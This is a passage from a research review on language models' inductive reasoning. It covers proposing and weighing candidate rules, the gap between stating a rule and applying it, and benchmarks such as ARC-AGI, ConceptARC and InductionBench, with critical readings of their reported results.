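The tuned prior also worked for Ellis's two new colour rules, although tuning hadn't helped Gemma-7B on them. Without further tuning, the system predicted that people would learn the majority-colour rule after two sets and the least-common-colour rule after four. People actually needed two sets for the first and three for the second.

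### When the true rule is missing

If no proposal is correct, weighing the proposals can't help. It can even hide the problem, because the weights always add up to 1. If "multiples of three" had been the only consistent rule among the five proposals, it would have received a weight of 1.

Generating more proposals raises the chance of including the true rule, but slowly. If each independent proposal has a probability $q$ of being the true rule, the chance that $N$ proposals include it is $1-(1-q)^N$. With 64 proposals, this chance is 47% if $q$ is 1 in 100 and 6% if $q$ is 1 in 1,000.

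Many of the proposals are also repeats. In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) sampled programs from GPT-4o-mini for List Functions and counted two as the same if they gave the same outputs. On tasks the model failed, eight samples contained 2.9 distinct programs on average and 32 samples contained 7.9, so three quarters of the larger batch repeated wrong answers. Raising the temperature made the programs more varied, but accuracy stopped improving beyond a temperature of 1, and at the highest settings much of the output was no longer usable code.

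*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeated themselves on problems where every valid answer could be listed. In one problem, the model is given a top view of a grid, showing which squares hold stacks of blocks, and must propose arrangements that match it. If three squares are occupied and a stack can be up to three blocks high, there are $3^3 = 27$ such arrangements. In another problem, the answers are diagrams of which things influence which. Each model made as many proposals as there were valid answers, so a model that never repeated itself or made a mistake would find them all.

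GPT-5 found 98.8% of the valid arrangements when there were 27 of them. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the problems, it found a smaller share, although every arrangement it proposed was still valid.

| Share of valid answers found | Influence diagrams (160 valid) | Block arrangements (125 valid) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that a model keeps returning to a few favoured answers. The figures suggest a milder problem. Someone who drew 160 times from 160 answers, all equally likely on every draw, would find only about 63% of them because some would repeat by chance. Most of the scores are above that. However, the models had an advantage over random draws because their input included their earlier proposals. They evidently used these, but not well enough to avoid repeats in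 a long series.

In a third problem, the models had to propose logical formulas that fit a few observations, and they did much worse. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found 48% of the valid formulas and GPT-4o found 14%. Both invalid and repeated proposals contributed to these low scores.

Chen and colleagues also tried three times as many proposals on this problem. The share found rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and by 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra proposals can't undo earlier finds, so the drops presumably reflect differences between runs and don't show that sampling more is useless. On ARC, Wang and colleagues found that the share of tasks with at least one correct description kept rising up to 64 samples, though more and more slowly.

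### Getting more varied proposals

Asking for several rules at once is an easy way to reduce repetition. Ellis found that asking GPT-4 for lists of ten rules gave more variety than repeatedly asking for one, with no loss of quality. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found the same for language models' answers more generally. With the same budget, lists were more varied than separate samples and about as good, and so were answers produced one after another by a model that could see its earlier ones.

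Lee and colleagues applied the idea one step earlier. They first prompt the model for a list of different concepts that might be relevant, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting", and then for one rule per concept, with the concept as a hint. If the hidden rule is to give the length of a list, "counting" helps the model find it, but "arithmetic operations" does not.

With eight proposals per task, this raised average accuracy on four sets of tasks by 3.3 points for GPT-4o, 4.5 for GPT-4o-mini, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-72B and 5.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. The number of distinct proposals rose only slightly, for instance from 4.1 to 4.7 out of eight for GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues also tried the method with a single proposal, to check whether the hints simply improved the models' reasoning. This gave no consistent benefit, which suggests that the gains came from the variety of proposals.

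Chen and colleagues tried to draw out rules that models tend to overlook. On one set of logical problems, none of the seven models found a single valid formula with more than three operators (words like "and" or "not"). When they were asked for formulas with exactly one operator, exactly two and so on, Grok-4 found 17% of the longer formulas, and three other models found 3%. The overall share of valid formulas found rose from 5% to 14% for GPT-4o but fell from 39% to 31% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also divided the proposals according to how many valid formulas of each length existed, which a real learner wouldn't know.

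### Revising rules as examples arrive

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the examples come in, because the likelihoods are multiplied together, but order affects what people conclude. In an experiment by Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017), people who saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tended to settle on the rule "numbers around 30". When 31 came second to last, they tended to settle on "multiples of three" and disregard 31 as an exception.

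Piriyakulkij, Ellis and colleagues reproduced this effect with a system that keeps only a limited number of candidate rules. When a new example arrives, GPT-4 proposes revisions to the current rules. The system then reweighs the rules, drops improbable ones and duplicates probable ones. If the early examples have filled the pool with rules about numbers near 30, the system may never add "multiples of three". People relied even more on their first impression when they had to memorise other numbers at the same time. Cutting the system's pool from 70 rules to 20 had a similar effect.

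Their likelihood for the number game scores a rule only on how well it matches the examples, not on its size. The choice between a broad rule and a narrow one therefore depends on the prior and on which rules GPT-4 proposes. Explaining the order effects may not require the size principle, but it is unclear how the system would handle suspicious coincidences without it.

They also tested the system on all 250 List Functions tasks, for which human results exist. With five proposals, it predicted how difficult tasks are for people far better than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000 candidates per example. On 70 of the 100 easier tasks, it matched people's learning curves more closely than the alternatives did. A version that processed all the examples at once matched people less well.

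Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that people may also find rules by considering just a few good candidates. The comparison of five with 500,000 overstates the gain in efficiency because it leaves out the computation inside GPT-4 and everything it had learned beforehand. Another study of rule search on list functions, *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025), is more sceptical and argues that language models approximate human reasoning only under narrow conditions.

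Although their paper dates from September 2026, Piriyakulkij and colleagues mainly used GPT-4. They avoided reasoning models, arguing that training a model to find a single correct answer makes it less suited to producing many plausible ones. Chen and colleagues' results don't support that argument. On the harder versions of all three problems, the reasoning models found more of the valid answers than GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B did.

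### Refining proposals and training the proposer

A system can also improve a rule that nearly works instead of proposing more new ones. Lee and colleagues compared eight independent proposals with a version of Qiu and colleagues' propose-select-refine loop, which makes four proposals and then four revisions of the best one. On 100 List Functions tasks, the loop raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 52% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 43% to 39%, apparently because revision helps only if the model can use the feedback. Proposing rules from different concepts did better than either method for both models, with 53% for GPT-4o and 49% for GPT-4o-mini.

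All these methods leave the language model unchanged. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes SOAR, a system in which the model writes and revises programs for ARC tasks and is then trained on them. Failed programs are useful too, because a program that is wrong for one task is correct for the task defined by the outputs it produces. After several rounds of searching and training, SOAR solved 52% of ARC's public test set, while GPT-4.1 solved 8% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 21% without SOAR. Those figures don't separate the effects of training and searching, but training, unlike weighing candidates, can make the model more likely to propose a rule it would otherwise hardly ever propose.

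## Stating a rule and applying it

How well a language model states a rule is a poor guide to how well it applies the rule, and vice versa. People are more consistent: someone who has worked out that the hidden rule is "sort the list" can usually sort the next list. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 often produced wrong grids even when a person had written out the rule for it. Yet it labelled "wudsy" shapes fairly accurately without recovering most of the rules behind them. A model's score on new items can therefore understate or overstate what it has worked out from the examples.

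### GPT-4 applying its own rules

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) scored the two steps separately, mainly with GPT-4. In the fullest version of their method, GPT-4 sees the examples and proposes five rules. A program applies each rule to the examples and picks the one that gets the most right. If that rule gets some wrong, GPT-4 sees those examples with the correct outputs and the rule's outputs, and proposes five new rules. The loop stops when a rule fits every example, or after three rounds.

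They used four kinds of task:

- In ACRE, some objects turn on a light. GPT-4 sees which groups of objects turned it on and sorts the objects into those that trigger it, those that don't and those that the examples leave undetermined.
- In MiniSCAN, GPT-4 works out a small grammar that translates made-up words into sequences of colours.
- List Functions is the collection of list tasks that Wang and colleagues also used.
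- MiniARC consists of grid puzzles like those in ARC, but only five cells wide and five high.

For ACRE and MiniSCAN, a purpose-built program could apply the rules as GPT-4 wrote them. For the other two tasks, GPT-4 translated its rules into Python and a computer ran the code. Qiu and colleagues then tested the final rule on new items. To see whether GPT-4 could apply the same rule itself, they gave it the rule and a new input, without the examples, and asked for the output.

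| GPT-4's accuracy | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New items answered correctly** | | | | |
| From the examples, without stating a rule | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Own rule, applied by a program | 82.5% | 93.3% | 71.2% | 18.7% |
| Own rule, applied by GPT-4 | 77.8% | 67.6% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| **Tasks with every new item correct** | | | | |
| From the examples, without stating a rule | 28.0% | 0% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
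| Own rule, applied by a program | 59.0% | 85.0% | 61.2% | 14.6% |
| Own rule, applied by GPT-4 | 47.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did worse on all four datasets when it applied its own rules. The drop was largest on MiniSCAN, where the share of tasks with a perfect score fell from 85% to zero. The rules were the same, so GPT-4 had worked out far more about MiniSCAN's languages than its own translations suggest.

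Misapplying rules also makes them harder to find, because a learner that gets the wrong output from a correct rule may discard the rule or needlessly revise it. When GPT-4 replaced the program inside the loop and had to judge for itself which rules fitted the examples, it again solved no MiniSCAN task completely.

### How a correct rule goes wrong

Suppose a model has correctly worked out four rules of a language like those in MiniSCAN. "Siun" means BLUE, "dop" means RED, "mcneilt" triples the word before it, and "wem" swaps the parts on either side of it. (The rules for "siun" and "mcneilt" come from a sample prompt by Qiu and colleagues, and the other two are made up.) To translate "siun wem dop mcneilt", the model has to take four steps:

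1. Split the command at "wem", with "siun" before it and "dop mcneilt" after it.
2. Translate "dop mcneilt" as RED RED RED.
3. Translate "siun" as BLUE.
4. Swap the two parts, which gives RED RED RED BLUE.

A model that translates from left to right writes BLUE RED RED RED. It gets both colours right and triples the correct word, but the answer is wrong because it leaves out the swap.

Small errors like this add up. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, will translate about 66% of four-step commands correctly. Each MiniSCAN task has ten new commands, so the model will get a perfect score on only about 1.5% of tasks. GPT-4's figures, 67.6% and zero, are close to these. The program's errors are distributed differently because it applies its rules exactly and fails only where the rules are wrong. If its errors were scattered at random, an accuracy of 93.3% would give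 a perfect score on about half the tasks, but it got a perfect score on 85%.

Qiu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models don't really understand the rules they propose. The arithmetic above suggests instead that GPT-4 understood the rules but made mistakes applying them. People who can explain long multiplication also make mistakes when they do it in their heads. Qiu and colleagues did not test how well people apply rules they have stated, so it is unknown how large the gap is for people on these tasks.

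Asking GPT-4 to think step by step made little difference on three of the task types, and on ACRE it cut the share of perfectly solved tasks from 47% to 25%. Taking the most common of five answers didn't help either. This counts somewhat against slips as the cause, since writing out the steps should reduce them, although GPT-4 had no special training in long chains of thought.

The other 2023 models lost accuracy in the same way. Claude 2's accuracy on new MiniSCAN items fell from 41% to 4% when it applied its own rules. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, also often proposed malformed rules, and the loop improved on its direct answers only on ACRE.

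### Bad examples, strange words and clumsy rules

Qiu and colleagues also tested the effect of errors by changing one or two numbers in some of the example outputs in List Functions. When GPT-4 proposed a single rule without revising it, corrupting one of the eight examples lowered the share of perfectly solved tasks from 42.4% to 38.8%, and corrupting four lowered it to 12.4%.

With the full loop, even one bad example caused a substantial drop. This may be partly because the loop repeats revisions until a rule fits every example, including the bad one. GPT-4 tended to revise its rules by adding exceptions. In one case, it changed "remove the value 2" to a rule that removes 6 if the list contains a 6 and otherwise removes 2.

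People had trouble with bad examples too. Qiu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write rules for the same tasks, had others judge how well each rule matched the examples, and counted how often the judges preferred a rule or called it equally good. Without a warning, one wrong example reduced that share by 58% for GPT-4's rules and by 39% for people's. With a warning that some examples might be wrong, it fell by about a third for both. GPT-4's larger drop therefore came from not allowing for errors unless warned about them.

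Unfamiliar words had a smaller effect. When the colour words in MiniSCAN's outputs were replaced with made-up ones, leaving the grammar unchanged, the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved perfectly with a single proposed rule fell from 46% to 38%.

The crowdworkers' rules also differed from GPT-4's in style. For a MiniARC task that works like Tetris, one person described dropping the object and deleting any row that becomes full, while GPT-4 listed conditions for individual cells, such as replacing every 4 with a 0. On MiniARC, judges found the crowdworkers' rules clearer and a better match for the examples. On List Functions, the two sets of rules were about equally clear, though GPT-4's sometimes matched the examples less well. The comparison of clarity is weak because the judges agreed only slightly in their clarity ratings.

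When the prompt suggested ideas such as reflection and movement, GPT-4 wrote rules that sounded more human and mentioned squares and mirror images, but it solved no more of the MiniARC tasks.

### Is inferring a rule harder than applying it?

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, separated stating a rule from applying it more strictly. In their method, SolverLearner, a model sees the examples and writes a function, and a code interpreter runs the function on new inputs. They report near-perfect induction with this method. They also found that models struggle to apply rules in tasks with altered conventions.

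That conclusion depends on what counts as induction. Once the model has written a function, the interpreter runs it, so the model can't lose points for mistakes in applying the rule. This is a reasonable way to measure rule finding, but it doesn't show that a model will answer correctly when someone gives it examples and asks about a new case, which is how people usually encounter these tasks.

Near-perfect induction also does not hold across all tasks. Qiu and colleagues divided the work in much the same way, and GPT-4's rules perfectly solved 61% of the List Functions tasks and 15% of the MiniARC tasks. Even when a computer applies the rule without error, the score depends on how hard the rule is to find.

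In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They altered the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication, adding a constant to every result or reversing the digits of every number. In one condition, a model had to infer the change from up to 512 worked examples. In the other, the prompt stated the change, with or without examples.

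| Accuracy with altered arithmetic | 512 examples, rule not stated | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |

A model that ignored the changes and used ordinary arithmetic would still score about 20%, because the altered rule sometimes gives the usual answer.

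O'Brien and colleagues conclude that inferring a rule is harder than applying one. But a model that sees only examples has to do both, so this condition was bound to look harder. If a correct answer requires finding the rule and then applying it, and a model applies a rule it has found as well as one it has been told, then dividing the first column by the last gives a rough estimate of how often the model found the rule. The estimates are 61% for GPT-4o-mini and 90% for GPT-5, and both are probably too high because some answers are right by coincidence.

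The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Qiu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found that models scored higher when they did not have to apply the rule, and O'Brien and colleagues found that scores also rose when models did not have to find it. Which step appears harder depends on the tasks and on which step the researchers removed.

A rule stated in words can also be ambiguous. Suppose the rule reverses the digits of every number, including the result, and the problem is 123 + 10. Reversing the numbers gives 321 + 01, or 322, and reversing the result gives 223. A model that omits the last reversal answers 322, and one that uses ordinary arithmetic answers 133. But a hint stating only that digits "were reversed" doesn't make clear that the result must be reversed too. O'Brien and colleagues often added a note saying so.

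One of their sample prompts, which swaps the digits 1 and 7, appears to leave the result unswapped. It gives 10 × 3 as 210, which is right for 70 × 3, but their definition also swaps the digits in the result, so the answer should be 270. Ambiguous hints may help explain why GPT-5 did better with 512 examples and no stated rule than with a stated rule and no examples.

Qwen2.5-72B at first mostly gave the answer that ordinary arithmetic would give. As the number of examples increased, it did this less often but made more mistakes that fitted neither ordinary arithmetic nor the new rule. O'Brien and colleagues interpret these mistakes as failed attempts to use the new rule. The model could also have applied a wrong rule correctly, and the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

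### Right answers without the right rule

In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) tested whether models that can state a rule also predict well from examples. Each hidden rule was a linear function, $f(x) = ax + b$, and the model saw five input-output pairs. Two pairs determine such a rule. If 4 gives 67 and 9 gives 167, then $a$ is $100/5 = 20$, $b$ is $-13$, and 15 must give 287.

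In one prompt the model had to state the function, and in another it had to predict the next output directly from the examples. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation between succeeding at one and succeeding at the other was 0.0013, practically zero. This is surprisingly low because some functions should be easier than others both to state and to use, so even two unrelated procedures should succeed on some of the same problems.

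GPT-4-turbo selected the correct function so consistently that the correlation couldn't be calculated for it. But when it predicted directly from the examples, it was right only 30% of the time. Telling it the function raised this to 96%. GPT-4-turbo could therefore find the rule and apply it, but it usually didn't combine the two when asked only for the next number.

Liu and colleagues also found little relation between the two skills in a made-up language of colour words. They found a small positive relation in translating Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, but the models translated it badly.

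A model without the correct rule may still predict correctly by giving new items outputs like those of similar examples. Li and colleagues argue in *MIRAGE* (2025) that models often get new cases right this way.

Two of Qiu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On MiniARC, GPT-4 got 33% of new grids right when it answered directly but only 19% when a program applied its rules. It solved about the same share of tasks perfectly either way (14% and 15%), so the extra right answers mostly came one or two at a time, in tasks it didn't fully solve. Resemblance is less useful when the new lists are longer, or the new grids larger, than those in the examples, and in these cases GPT-4's accuracy generally fell more when it answered directly than when a program applied its rules.

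### Correct grids, unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined the rules behind correct answers. They gave three reasoning models 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside", and asked for both an output grid and the rule behind it. They then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit.

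One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the intended rule is to pick the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4 instead described finding the values that appear least often, putting them in numerical order and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

| With Python tools | Grids as text: correct | Correct text grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Grids as images: correct | Grids as images: intended rule stated |
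|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the grids as images, got 73% right. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, well below the share for any of the models.

That comparison is incomplete, because about 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. If they were similar to the classified rules, it would be about 9%. The second figure seems more likely, but the difference between models and people is less certain than it appears from the raw shares.

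Also, in the text version, models saw numbers where people saw colours, so they could find patterns in the numbers that people couldn't see. In one case, o3 treated the colour with the larger number as special, although the numbering was arbitrary. People might do the same if they saw the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that others credited models with humanlike abstraction because of their high scores on the text version.

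The puzzle's designers chose one of many rules that fit, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily a reasoning error. These results show that the models' rules often differ from people's. The difference matters when the two rules give different answers for a new item. For example, the second-smallest-value rule would fail on a row where the middle colour had a different number.

When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was nearly 18 percentage points. Much of this gap came from errors in perception rather than reasoning. The models misjudged the size of grids, put objects slightly out of place and confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

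### Does the stated rule produce the answer?

A model might state one rule but reach its answer another way. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule stated with it, whether or not that rule was correct, and found that at least 92% did for every model, with both text and images. They take this as evidence that the stated rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

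As with GPT-4's "wudsy" rules, the agreement between rule and grid is weak evidence that the models used the rule to produce the grid, because they wrote the rule just before the answer. They had also reasoned at length before writing either, so they may have found the grid first and then described it. A better test would be to change the rule and see whether the grid changes with it.

Differences in prompting may explain why Liu and colleagues found no connection between rules and answers while Beger and colleagues found a close one. Liu and colleagues asked for the rule and the prediction in separate prompts, so the model did not have to use the rule when predicting. In the ConceptARC study by Beger and colleagues, the model's output already contained the rule when it wrote the grid. Stated rules may also vary from run to run. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of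 the puzzles, the rule was in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

The very large losses when models applied their own rules were measured in models from 2023. The reasoning models of 2025 seem much better at following a stated rule. GPT-5 scored 96.4% on altered arithmetic when it had both the rule and examples, and the grids that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produced nearly always matched the rules they stated. These tasks differ from those of Qiu and colleagues, so the results don't show how much the gap has closed, but errors in applying a known rule no longer seem to be the main difficulty on small text problems.

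For 2026 models, the evidence is indirect. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models with public weights, not the strongest proprietary systems. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

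In about 70% of the puzzles, the model got some grids right and others wrong. If it had found the right rule and applied it without mistakes, it would have solved all ten grids in each puzzle. The researchers scored only the grids, so there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have found the right rule and sometimes misapplied it, or it may have found a rule that works for only some of the grids.

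In another experiment, they trained a small network from scratch on the same puzzles. It fully solved 2% of them with three examples per puzzle and 58% with 24. Three examples were too few for that network to learn most of the rules, even though a human reviewer had judged them enough to determine each rule. The same may be true of Qwen3.5-27B, but the large models did not get the extra examples.

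Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read the examples. Puzzles that require the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity. At the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle with the same operation produced more similar activity than one with a different operation in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The activity therefore seems to reflect the kind of change before the model starts to answer. The full rule also specifies which objects to change, and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses the information about the kind of change when it produces a grid. Asking the model to write its rule as a program, and running that program on all ten grids, would distinguish wrong rules from errors in applying a correct one.

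## Inductive reasoning benchmarks and the effect of step-by-step reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models and track progress. Some induction benchmarks score only the answers to new cases, while others score the rule itself. They also differ in how many rules fit their examples. Both differences affect what a high score means and matter in a dispute over whether step-by-step reasoning improves or harms induction.

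### ARC's puzzles and games

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the best-known series of inductive reasoning benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 contains the coloured-grid puzzles that Wang and colleagues used to test GPT-4, and ARC-AGI-2 contains newer puzzles of the same kind.

A puzzle can have one accepted answer but several defensible rules. In a made-up, simplified puzzle with rows of four cells, the first example has red in only the second cell, and in the output red fills that cell and everything to its right. The second example has blue in only the third cell, and blue fills the last two cells. If the new row has green in only the first cell, the answer is four green cells. "Each colour spreads right until it meets another colour" and "the first colour spreads to the right edge" both give this answer. The two rules can differ only on rows with more than one coloured cell.

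According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves every puzzle.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's newest benchmark, a set of turn-based games without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, so they have to produce their own evidence. Many sequences of moves can win, and the score depends partly on how many moves a player needs.

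OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026, according to *Results*, ARC Prize's own list of scores. The table shows a selection from that list, including both of GPT-6 Astra's main results on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model and date of entry (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 95.0% | 62.7% (standard) or 99.9% (adapter) |
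| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The list doesn't name the harness used for the November scores, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, so the later scores near 100% may come from the adapter too. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with earlier models, such as GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5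 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solve about four in five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of ARC-AGI-3. Evidently a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples it is given and still fail when it has to collect the examples itself and keep track of them.

### What the ARC gains show about the rules

Models now produce the intended grid for nearly all ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but their scores don't measure whether they use the intended rule. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3 often failed to state the intended rule even when its grid was correct. Repeating that study with the 2026 models would show whether they do better.

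ARC-AGI-3 gives somewhat better evidence that a model has learned something close to the real mechanics, since a player who misunderstands the controls wastes moves. ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median for people who completed the level on 96% of levels. This makes blind trial and error an unlikely explanation.

Astra's notes also record mechanics explicitly. In one game, it wrote down which screen coordinates rotated or lengthened each coloured part, then planned a sequence of changes to the parts. But ARC Prize chose these notes as illustrations and didn't score them. A player can also finish a game with a rule that covers only the situations in that game.

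### Rules for rewriting strings

In *InductionBench*, Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of strings and asked them to state the shortest set of rules that turns each input into its output. Each problem has exactly one best answer.

Suppose the only letters are a and b. The strings a, b, aa, ab and bb stay the same, while ba becomes bb. The obvious rule is that an a turns into b when it follows a b, but this is ambiguous for baa. If "follows a b" refers to the input, only the first a changes, and the output is bba. If it refers to the output written so far, the second a also follows a b, and the output is bbb.

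The six examples fit both versions. Hua and colleagues remove the ambiguity by telling the model which kind of rule to look for and how many letters it can depend on (called $k$, here 2). Given that information, the examples determine the function completely, and each function has only one shortest rule set. In the number game, by contrast, the learner has to supply the assumptions.

The scores are recall, the share of the true rules that the model outputs; precision, the share of its output rules that are true; and compatibility, which is 1 if its rules reproduce every example and 0 otherwise. One hard setting had an alphabet of four letters, three rules and a $k$ of 4. For rules that depend on the input, the smallest sufficient sample in this setting contains all 340 strings of one to four letters, and the models received twice as many.

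| Rules that depend on the input | Recall | Precision | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 36.7% | 22.1% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 73.3% | 59.6% | 10% |

OpenAI's o3-mini found most of the individual rules, but its compatibility was only 10%, meaning it found the complete set for one of the ten problems in that setting. When models missed a rule, they usually overlooked the pattern entirely. The next most common error was stating the rule too broadly, and stating it too narrowly was less common.

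The benchmark's overall compatibility score of 5.69% for o3-mini understates the model's performance. The score weights each setting by the number of letters raised to the power $k$, so the settings with $k = 4$ make up 86% of it. No model succeeded on those settings, but o3-mini earned about two fifths of the remaining 14%. With logarithmic weights, its score is 33.93%.

### When more examples don't help

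In *InductionBench*, compatibility fell steeply as the sample grew, to nearly zero with four or five times the necessary number of examples. Extra examples should have made the rule easier to find, or at least no harder. Repeating the same examples to fill the same space lowered compatibility much less. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models' induction isn't robust.

But the added strings were also less helpful than the original ones. For rules that depend on the input, the minimal sample already contains every string of up to $k$ letters, so any new string must be longer. A short pair such as ba and bb shows a rule directly, while several rules may apply at once in a longer string. The models may have had trouble picking out the informative examples.

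*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether models could infer how DNA letters translate into amino acids in made-up genetic codes. It also found that long examples are harder to use. GPT-4.1 scored 36.9% with 64 sequences of 100 letters but 25.6% with four sequences of 1,600 letters, the same total amount of text.

*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests induction from many examples, because most earlier benchmarks gave fewer than ten. The model sees inputs and outputs of a hidden function and has to produce the output for a new input. In a made-up example, the function returns the part of a word from a given letter onwards, so "planet, 3" gives "anet" and "orange, 5" gives "ge". These two examples don't show what the function returns for "go, 4", where the word is too short. It could reasonably return either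 an empty answer or an error message. Hundreds of examples would probably include such a case.

### Hidden rules in chess, cards and dice

Jin, Luo and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that models trained to reason step by step did worse at finding hidden rules than models without that training. They showed the models records of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules of each game. Some rules were normal, such as moving a chess piece any number of squares diagonally. Others were invented, such as moving a piece any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically, or winning at dice whenever the total is a prime number.

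The four models without reasoning training were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2. The four reasoning models were o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini. Most models found over 90% of the normal rules. On the invented chess rule just described, models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The gaps were similar on the invented rules of the other games.

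Jin and colleagues compared different models, not the same model with and without reasoning, and three of the four reasoning models were small. The version of DeepSeek-R1 they tested, for example, had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. But o3, which was not small, also did worse on the invented rules, so size can't fully explain the reasoning models' worse results.

The scoring may also have penalised reasonable answers. Each chess piece appears at least three times in a record. Suppose a piece's three moves end five columns right and two rows up, one right and two down, and three left and two up. These moves fit the designers' invented rule, but they also fit "move to any square two rows away". The designers' rule differs only in that the straight part can also be vertical, which these moves don't show. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the designers' rule and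 rejected answers that left out a condition, so a model could lose the point for a rule that fit every move it was shown.

### The theory of how reasoning goes wrong

Jin and colleagues explain their result with a model of reasoning as a series of small corrections. At step $k$, the reasoner poses a sub-question, gets an answer and adjusts its current belief. If $e_k$ is the distance between that belief and the truth, then

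$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ measures how well the sub-question addresses the remaining error, $\varepsilon_k$ is random error in the answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight the reasoner gives the answer. The three sources of error are a badly chosen sub-question, a wrong answer to it, and stopping too early or too late. A misleading sub-question has a negative $\alpha_k$, which makes the error grow. With $\alpha_k$ at −0.5 and $\gamma_k$ at 0.5, each step multiplies the existing error by 1.25.

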